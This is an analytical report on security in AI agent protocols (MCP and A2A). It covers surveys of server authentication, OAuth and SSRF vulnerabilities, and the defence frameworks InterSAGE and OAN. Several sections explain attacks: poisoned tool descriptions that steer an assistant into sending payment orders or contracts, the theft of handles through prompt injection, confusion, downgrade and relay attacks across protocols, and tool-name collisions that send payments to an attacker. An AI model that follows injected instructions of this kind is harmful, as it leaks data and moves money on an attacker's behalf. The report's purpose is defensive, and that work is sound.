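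MCP servers also vary in what they enforce. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an opening message in MCP's format, and 7,973 gave a valid answer. They checked 100 of these by hand, and all but one were MCP servers.

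| How the server identifies callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Some servers don't need authentication, such as one that offers public weather data. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the 40.55% is a poor estimate of how many companies are exposing private data. One server in the sample, however, belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

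*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which includes servers with fixed tokens. The servers in these counts were not necessarily all open to everyone, but many of the fixed tokens in *Exposed by Design* were predictable or even empty, so some servers that appeared to have authentication effectively had none. Across a larger group of 640 servers, the paper counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands without requiring a credential. It identified these tools from their names and descriptions, so some may have done less than described.

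Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. For example, some servers let anybody register a client with any callback address. An attacker could register one, get a user to approve it, and receive the authorization code. Other servers didn't show the user where the code would go. The researchers stopped before taking any real user's data, and their reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

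All 119 servers tested had a flaw, but they make up only about 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey, so the result can't be generalized to the rest. The researchers tested only servers with dynamic client registration, because they couldn't automate tests of the others, and 96.6% of the 119 had a flaw in that feature. They also left out 316 servers whose owners restricted access too tightly to test, and these may well have been better protected.

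*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on the German web host Mittwald, which offered an MCP server so that customers' AI assistants could manage their hosting accounts. An attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens and then compromised 56 customer projects without needing a password.

### Servers behind the current revision

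The survey dates from May 2026, so it can't show how many servers follow the 28 July revision. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that all four SDKs in MCP's top tier supported the new version by the end of the first day. But a server benefits only once its operator installs the new SDK, and nothing forces operators to update.

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, argues that any server from MCP's first year probably relies on assumptions the specification has since dropped. This seems likely because the first release had no authorization rules, but Dhamsania doesn't say how many such servers there are. The best available clue is that 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the May survey (46.0%) advertised dynamic registration, which MCP deprecated two months later. Some of these servers may also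 have supported a newer method.

Supporting old protocol versions can create security flaws. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which lets agents query databases, still accepted connections under the 2024 revision of MCP. According to *CVE-2026-9739*, Google's developers added settings to control which websites could contact the server, but the code for the older connections still contained a line that admitted every website, so the new settings didn't protect those connections. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10.

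Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* explains that version 0.25.0 of the same product let operators restrict the host names that the server accepts, but still allowed all of them by default because a stricter setting would have broken existing installations. The server prints a warning when it starts, but an operator who installs the update and ignores the warning is as exposed as before.

Clients have the same problem. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that a malicious server could steal a client's credentials by redirecting part of the login. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix this, but an application built on an affected version stays vulnerable until its developer updates it. Dana would have trouble finding out which version her assistant uses.

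### The same unchecked request in five organisations

Suppose Dana's file server can also download an invoice from a link. Her assistant passes on a link from a supplier's email, and the server fetches it from inside the company's network. If the server doesn't check where the link leads, the supplier could direct it to a payroll system that outsiders can't reach. This attack is known as server-side request forgery (SSRF).

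In May 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that this was a structural problem with MCP servers. He predicted that, if he was right, teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations have since fixed a flaw of this kind after he told them about it. They are Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

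Google's flaw was in the same database toolbox. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 did some basic input cleaning but followed redirects without checking the final address, so an attacker could redirect the toolbox's requests to an internal system. A malicious prompt in data that an agent reads could also trigger this. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, and its fix lets operators list which addresses to allow or block.

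JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One accepted only addresses on an approved list of domains, while the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the software from an Amazon project that never fetched caller-supplied addresses, so the mistake didn't come from Amazon's code. Much of what Stanciuc reports about the four organisations other than Google comes from Mohiuddin's own account. He also says that five MCP servers run by the US federal government, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved problems.

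Mohiuddin's prediction came true, but this supports his argument less than it seems to. SSRF was a common mistake in web software long before MCP existed, so some MCP developers would probably make it anyway. To show that MCP makes the mistake more likely, he would need to compare MCP servers with ordinary web services, or at least say how many servers he tested without finding the flaw.

*Analisi di sicurezza su implementazioni MCP open source* (2026), published in April 2026 by the Italian government's security team, CERT-AgID, gives him some independent support. It describes the same flaw in an open-source MCP server, where a tool for fetching documents could be used to send requests into a private network. An MCP server often receives addresses from a model that has read untrusted text, which gives an attacker an extra way to supply an address.

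Mohiuddin also raised his concerns with the IETF in a personal draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), which expired on 3 December. The draft states that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements. This is overstated, because the authorization rules contain several, such as the requirement that a server reject tokens meant for another server. The rules for tool descriptions and outgoing requests are much less extensive.

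### Whether "protocol pivoting" is a new class of flaw

Mohiuddin's work has become known as "protocol pivoting", which the May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting* calls a new class of attack. An attacker gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between that protocol and another, and gains a capability that only the second offers. In Dana's case, a poisoned MCP tool description might make her assistant send the accounting agent a payment order over A2A. The accounting agent would accept the order because it came from an authenticated client. *Protocol Pivoting* argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would run alone, so a defence in one can miss an attack that crosses into the other.

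Others think the name describes something familiar. Le Fil IA's *MCP pour la communication entre agents* (2026) calls the technique a form of prompt injection, in which one agent passes malicious instructions to another that trusts it. A pseudonymous commentator in claudenews's *The scary part isn't "new AI," it's old trust mistakes* (2026) takes a similar view but thinks the label is useful as a warning. Neither source is strong evidence. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, and no person reads them before publication. claudenews also reports that security experts interviewed by the news site Ars Technica disagreed on the question.

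The five fixes are evidence that different teams make the same mistake in MCP servers, but they don't support the preprint's claim of a new class. Google filed its flaw under SSRF, an existing category, and an attacker could exploit it without a second agent protocol.

The attack on Dana's payments also combines known attacks. The poisoned description is a prompt injection, and her assistant becomes a confused deputy when it uses its standing with the accounting firm on the attacker's behalf. The accounting agent can't detect that the payment order began in a tool description. The critics are probably right that this class of attack isn't new. But testers would have to test the MCP and A2A connections together to find it, because the MCP connection alone would show an odd message leaving the assistant, and the A2A connection alone would show a valid payment order from a known customer.

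## Whether enforcement can be made consistent

Suppose the furniture maker wants a rule that its contracts may go only to the accounting firm. Dana's assistant, the file server, the currency converter, the accounting agent and any agent the accounting firm uses would all have to follow it. Several organisations wrote these programs, which communicate over two protocols.

### Three meanings of consistency

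Someone who asks for consistent enforcement might want any of three things:

- Uniform checks: every implementation makes the same protocol checks. For example, every MCP server rejects a token meant for another server.
- Uniform decisions: the same request gets the same answer everywhere. If Dana may not open the payroll file through one server, she can't get it through another.
- Uniform protection: the same attack fails everywhere, whichever host, framework or model the target uses.

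Uniform checks are the easiest kind of consistency to achieve, but they don't guarantee the other kinds. Two servers can both verify a user's token correctly and still apply different rules about who may read invoices. Some of these differences are deliberate, since A2A lets each operator decide who may share a conversation.

Protection can vary even more. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the same attacks succeeded at widely different rates on different models. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), gives an example that involves no attack, in which one travel assistant might connect a request to an earlier email about a holiday while another treats it as new. An attacker can exploit this by planting misleading context beforehand.

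Uniform checks can also repeat a mistake everywhere they are used. For example, MCP clients that follow the July 2026 rules are all exposed to a mix-up attack when a login service doesn't support the iss field.

### The argument that it can be done

The case for consistent enforcement rests on up to five premises:

1. The rules are mandatory.
2. Somebody can test compliance from outside.
3. Identity and permissions keep their meaning when a request crosses from one protocol to another.
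4. Some party is responsible for each check.
5. Software can tell trusted instructions apart from untrusted text.

Making checks uniform within one protocol requires only mandatory rules, outside tests and a responsible party. Making decisions uniform across MCP and A2A also requires identity and permissions to mean the same thing in both. Making protection uniform seems to require all five premises, although the last may be avoidable.

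### Mandatory rules and old versions

MCP's authorization rules contain many requirements marked "MUST", but implementing the rules at all is optional. The NSA notes that MCP's core specification didn't require tokens to expire or rotate. It also quotes MCP's own documentation as saying that the protocol can't enforce its security principles.

A rule can be mandatory in the current version and still not bind everyone, because older versions are still supported. According to MLOps Community, servers built on the new SDKs still accept connections under the November 2025 revision, and the old SDKs will get security patches for at least six months. This lets clients upgrade at their own pace, but a client that follows the November rules doesn't have to make the iss check.

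This premise is probably the easiest to fix, because the maintainers can change a SHOULD to a MUST, as they plan to do for the iss field. Requiring authorization everywhere would be harder to justify, since some public servers have nothing to protect. Customers can be stricter without waiting for the specification to change. For example, the furniture maker could refuse to connect any remote server that handles its files but doesn't require authorization.

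### What outside tests can show

A conformance test sends a program prepared messages and compares its replies with the specification. To test audience binding, a tester could send a server a valid token for a different server and check whether the server rejects it. According to mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, a proposed change to the MCP standard now needs matching scenarios in the conformance suite before it can become final. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* adds that SDK developers had ten weeks to validate the new version.

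People who propose changes to MCP must have a test for each new rule. Writing the test should make the rule clearer, but the requirement doesn't make server operators run it.

Outside tests also can't detect every violation. A file server that breaks the rules by forwarding Dana's token to the storage company may still return a normal reply, so the tester couldn't notice the violation, though the storage company could. Somebody would also have to look at the host's screen to find out whether an approval prompt shows all of a tool's inputs.

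Zhou and colleagues found many flaws by testing servers from outside, but they could automate these tests only for servers with dynamic registration. A passing result also applies only to the version and settings tested, and an operator can change either later.

### Identity and permissions across protocols

Anbiaee and colleagues, writing in February 2026, found that MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP make very different assumptions about identity. They assessed twelve weaknesses in each protocol, scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 3:

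risk = likelihood × impact.

A result of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. The table shows how the protocols compare when a new agent or tool joins.

| Protocol | How the researchers describe identity | Risk when joining |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Tools and agents can register without strict identity checks | Higher |
| A2A | OAuth credentials, with an Agent Card that the agent's owner writes | Middle |
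| Agora | Agents declare their own identity, and proof is optional | Higher |
| ANP | Decentralised identifiers, which an agent proves with a cryptographic key | Low to medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on the protocols' designs because there were few public deployments to study. Some are out of date. For example, the researchers treated Agent Cards as unsigned, but A2A 1.0 lets providers sign them. The differences between the protocols matter more here than the scores.

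Anbiaee and colleagues warn that combining the protocols could allow confusion, downgrade and relay attacks. They don't work through an example of each, but the attacks could affect Dana's company like this:

- Confusion: a program accepts an identity as stronger than it really is. An MCP client's name is unverified. If a program translated the client's request into ANP and signed it with its own key, the next agent might treat the name as verified.
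- Downgrade: an attacker uses the connection with the weakest checks. If the accounting agent accepted payment orders through both ANP and Agora, an impostor without the right key could use Agora and claim to be the furniture maker.
- Relay: an attacker forwards a genuine message to a place where it has a different effect. Dana's approval to read October's invoices might reach the accounting agent as approval to pay them.

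A downgrade can also happen within one protocol. Google's database toolbox let callers avoid its newer restrictions by connecting with an old version of MCP. More generally, a security property can hold in each of two protocols but fail when they are combined. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits this principle to AgentRFC, an earlier formal analysis.

Anbiaee and colleagues propose that any software connecting the protocols should use a small common mapping of identity, capability and provenance, and tie each request to its protocol context. They don't give a format, but a record of one of Dana's requests might contain the following.

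| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Identity | Dana, as verified by her company's login service |
| Capability | Read one particular invoice |
| Provenance | The login service issued the permission, and Dana's assistant passed it on |
| Protocol context | An MCP request to the file server |

If someone relayed this record to the accounting agent over A2A, the context wouldn't match and the agent could reject it. The record would help against downgrades only if the agent required one on every connection, because an attacker could otherwise choose a connection that didn't require it.

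Capability is probably the hardest part to translate, because MCP servers define their own scopes and A2A requests don't name a skill. A translator can use the nearest equivalent, which might grant too much access, or refuse the request, which would block some legitimate work. Anbiaee and colleagues argue for the mapping but haven't tested it.

Their only experiment concerns MCP, where it can become unclear who provides a tool even without a second protocol. They connected a client to two servers, one honest and one belonging to an attacker, that offered a payment tool with the same name. The client tried to authorize a payment 100 times in each condition.

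| How the client chose a server | Condition | Payments sent to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list | Honest server listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First in the list | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match for the task | Honest server had the more convincing description | 0 of 100 |
| Best match for the task | Attacker had the more convincing description | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Attacker copied the honest description | 52 of 100 |

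The researchers built the client and chose its selection rules, so the results follow almost directly from the set-up. The result of 52 out of 100, for example, is about what a coin toss would give. The experiment shows that MCP doesn't prevent the mistake, but it doesn't measure how often real hosts make it.

A host could reduce the danger by adding the server's name to each tool's name, but it would still need to know which server belongs to the real payment company. Any common mapping would need this information too, because permission to use "the payment tool" could apply to any server's payment tool.

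### Who is responsible after the July revision

The organisations that rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports each left the checks to somebody else. Kale argues that the July 2026 revision worsens this problem by moving enforcement from the protocol to developers and users' machines. A company can no longer concentrate its checks on the start of a session, because every request is now independent. Information that used to belong to the session now travels in handles, which pass through the model's conversation.

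Kale warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to plant or read a handle, which he treats as a valid credential. A handle alone isn't enough on servers that follow MCP's guidance, because they tie each handle to a verified user, so a thief would also need Dana's token. But instructions in an invoice might make Dana's own assistant send the handle for the wrong batch of invoices. The server's check wouldn't catch this, because the handle and the token would both belong to her.

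His concern about MCP Apps is more convincing. This extension lets a server supply an interactive page that the host displays. An attacker might use one of the server's tools to store a malicious script, which would run when another user opened the page. The host should isolate the page in a sandbox, which gives the host's developer another security boundary to implement correctly.

However, developers already had much of this responsibility before July. In May, the NSA wrote that MCP left implementers to decide whether to tie a session to an identity. Removing sessions changed where developers have to check identity.

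The Model Context Protocol maintainers, who announced the revision six weeks before Kale's article, found that handles work better than hidden session state because the model can see them and pass them between tools. Kale worries about handles for the same reason. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the revision as hardening authorization.

Both views seem partly right. The revision made the login rules stricter, but developers still have to protect handles and the pages their applications display. A company can settle some of this by contract, as the furniture maker could with its accounting firm, but it may have no contract with the developer of a free currency converter.

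### Protection without perfect models

The premise about trusted instructions is the weakest, because no known method reliably separates them from untrusted text inside a model. A company also gets no benefit from the most resistant model in Shaikh and Montaruli's study if its host uses a different one.

The NSA advises companies to treat all tool output as untrusted, even from tools they have vetted. It recommends checking the output's length and scanning it for forbidden words and signs of prompt injection before passing it on. Like Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner for tool descriptions, these filters probably stop only the cruder attacks.

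Uniform protection may be possible without this premise if software outside the model limits what the assistant can do, for example by blocking emails to new addresses once it has read untrusted content. An instruction to email the contracts to a stranger would then fail whether or not the model recognised it as an attack. Such limits also block some legitimate work, as Maloyan and Namiot's tests showed.

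### Where one rule could cover many programs

Dana's company can't rewrite every program it uses, so it needs places where one rule can cover many of them.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it misses | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests | Replies to prepared messages | Hidden behaviour and later changes | Developers or operators, unless customers run the tests |
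| Gateway | Requests and replies that pass through it | Local servers and connections that bypass it | The company, which must route traffic through it |
| Policy check in the host | Tool descriptions, inputs, results and the conversation | What a remote server or agent does afterwards | The developer of each host |
| Sandbox and network controls | Access to files, programs and network addresses | Misuse of permitted access | Whoever runs the computer and network |
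| Shared trust system | Signed claims about identity and permission | Dishonest behaviour by approved members | Both parties and the issuers they rely on |

No protocol requires the furniture maker's rule about contracts, so a standard conformance test can't check it. To enforce it, a gateway would have to read each message and recognise text from a contract, perhaps after the model had summarised it. The NSA cautions that security proxies designed for MCP are still limited and immature.

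The host has better information, including which file the assistant opened and where the next call would send the text. But if employees use hosts from three companies, all three need to support the rule and interpret it the same way.

Sandboxes and network controls come closest to uniform protection, because they work the same way whatever the model outputs. The NSA recommends operating-system features such as AppContainer on Windows and AppArmor or SELinux on Linux, along with an outgoing proxy that permits only listed addresses and access methods.

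Even if the company sandboxes the currency converter, a poisoned description might cause the assistant to send the contracts with the email tool, which the proxy has to allow. The proxy also has to allow the accounting firm's address, and it cannot control what the firm's agent does with the files. For private data, the NSA prefers a local copy of an MCP server, which keeps more of the work under the company's control.

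The furniture maker would therefore probably need more than one of these controls. Network limits could block traffic to most destinations, and a host policy could check the content sent to the permitted ones. Neither would govern the accounting firm's own tools.

### InterSAGE and OAN

Once data reaches another company, both companies need evidence they can check. The NSA suggests extending MCP with signed messages that expire and can't be replayed. Two proposals, InterSAGE and OpenAgenet (OAN), would go much further by providing a shared trust system for agents that use MCP or A2A.

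Zou and colleagues divide InterSAGE into four layers:

1. Identity: a card binds an agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. Each part has its own signature.
2. Discovery: every advertised skill or tool has a signed credential that belongs to that agent.
3. Trust negotiation: permissions can only narrow as they pass from the developer to the operator and then to the running agent.
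4. Accountability: the agent signs a linked record of its actions, so that others can detect later changes.

The identity card would prevent an attacker who took over the accounting firm's server from presenting different code as the original developer's work. An Agent Card's signature can't show whether the running code is the original developer's because it covers only the card.

A skill credential shows that its issuer vouched for the agent, but a careless or dishonest issuer could vouch for a skill the agent doesn't have. Zou and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that an agent couldn't advertise a skill it lacks. InterSAGE is also still a design. They leave detailed proofs and benchmarks to later papers, so they haven't shown how well it works or how much overhead it adds.

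Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, concentrates on checks before two agents connect. Suppose Dana's assistant needs an agent for customs declarations:

1. A service called a Registrar checks the evidence that the agent's owner submits.
2. The Root, the central authority of one trust network, accepts a particular version of the agent's record and publishes it in a signed package.
3. A Discovery service includes the agent in its search results, but only if it has permission to list agents for that kind of work.
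4. Dana's assistant checks that the record is current and that both the Root and the Discovery service had authority to provide it.
5. The assistant signs its request. The signature covers both agents' identities, the content, the time and a number that it uses only once.

The freshness check would help against outdated Agent Cards, and the signature on the request would make a relayed or altered copy easy to reject. After these checks, MCP or A2A takes over from OAN. An approved customs agent could still copy Dana's contracts, and ordinary traffic between agents isn't visible to the Root.

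Xu reports a prototype and a public pilot, and describes gradual adoption in which a company could first publish its agents' identities and later use them in MCP and A2A exchanges. This is more realistic than replacing both protocols, but the checks help only when the other company takes part.

Each proposal could make checks uniform among its own members. Under OAN, separate trust networks would each have their own governance, and connecting them would require further rules. If the furniture maker joined OAN and the accounting firm chose InterSAGE, somebody would also have to translate identities and permissions between the two systems.

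### Guidance from the NSA and NIST

The NSA concludes that MCP's security depends more on careful implementation than on guarantees in the protocol. It advises companies to keep a list of their MCP servers and versions, scan their networks for servers that lack authentication or approval, and log every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved. Some of its advice about sessions is out of date because it is based on the November 2025 specification, but the advice on listing, scanning and logging doesn't depend on the protocol version.

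The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on identity standards for agents. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked how companies might identify agents and how existing standards might need to change. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In a later post based on public comments, NIST argued that many of the problems had existed in identity management for decades and that developers should build on existing standards.

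That advice fits the login and token problems best, since OAuth specialists had already solved many of them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Existing identity standards offer less help with poisoned tool descriptions. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agent systems and defences, open for comment until 18 December. Researchers still disagree about what counts as tool poisoning, so common definitions would make test results easier to compare.

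NIST's identity project also covers only part of Dana's problem. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project doesn't aim to identify or manage external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages might. It could help the furniture maker control Dana's assistant, but not an unfamiliar customs agent that the assistant finds in a registry.
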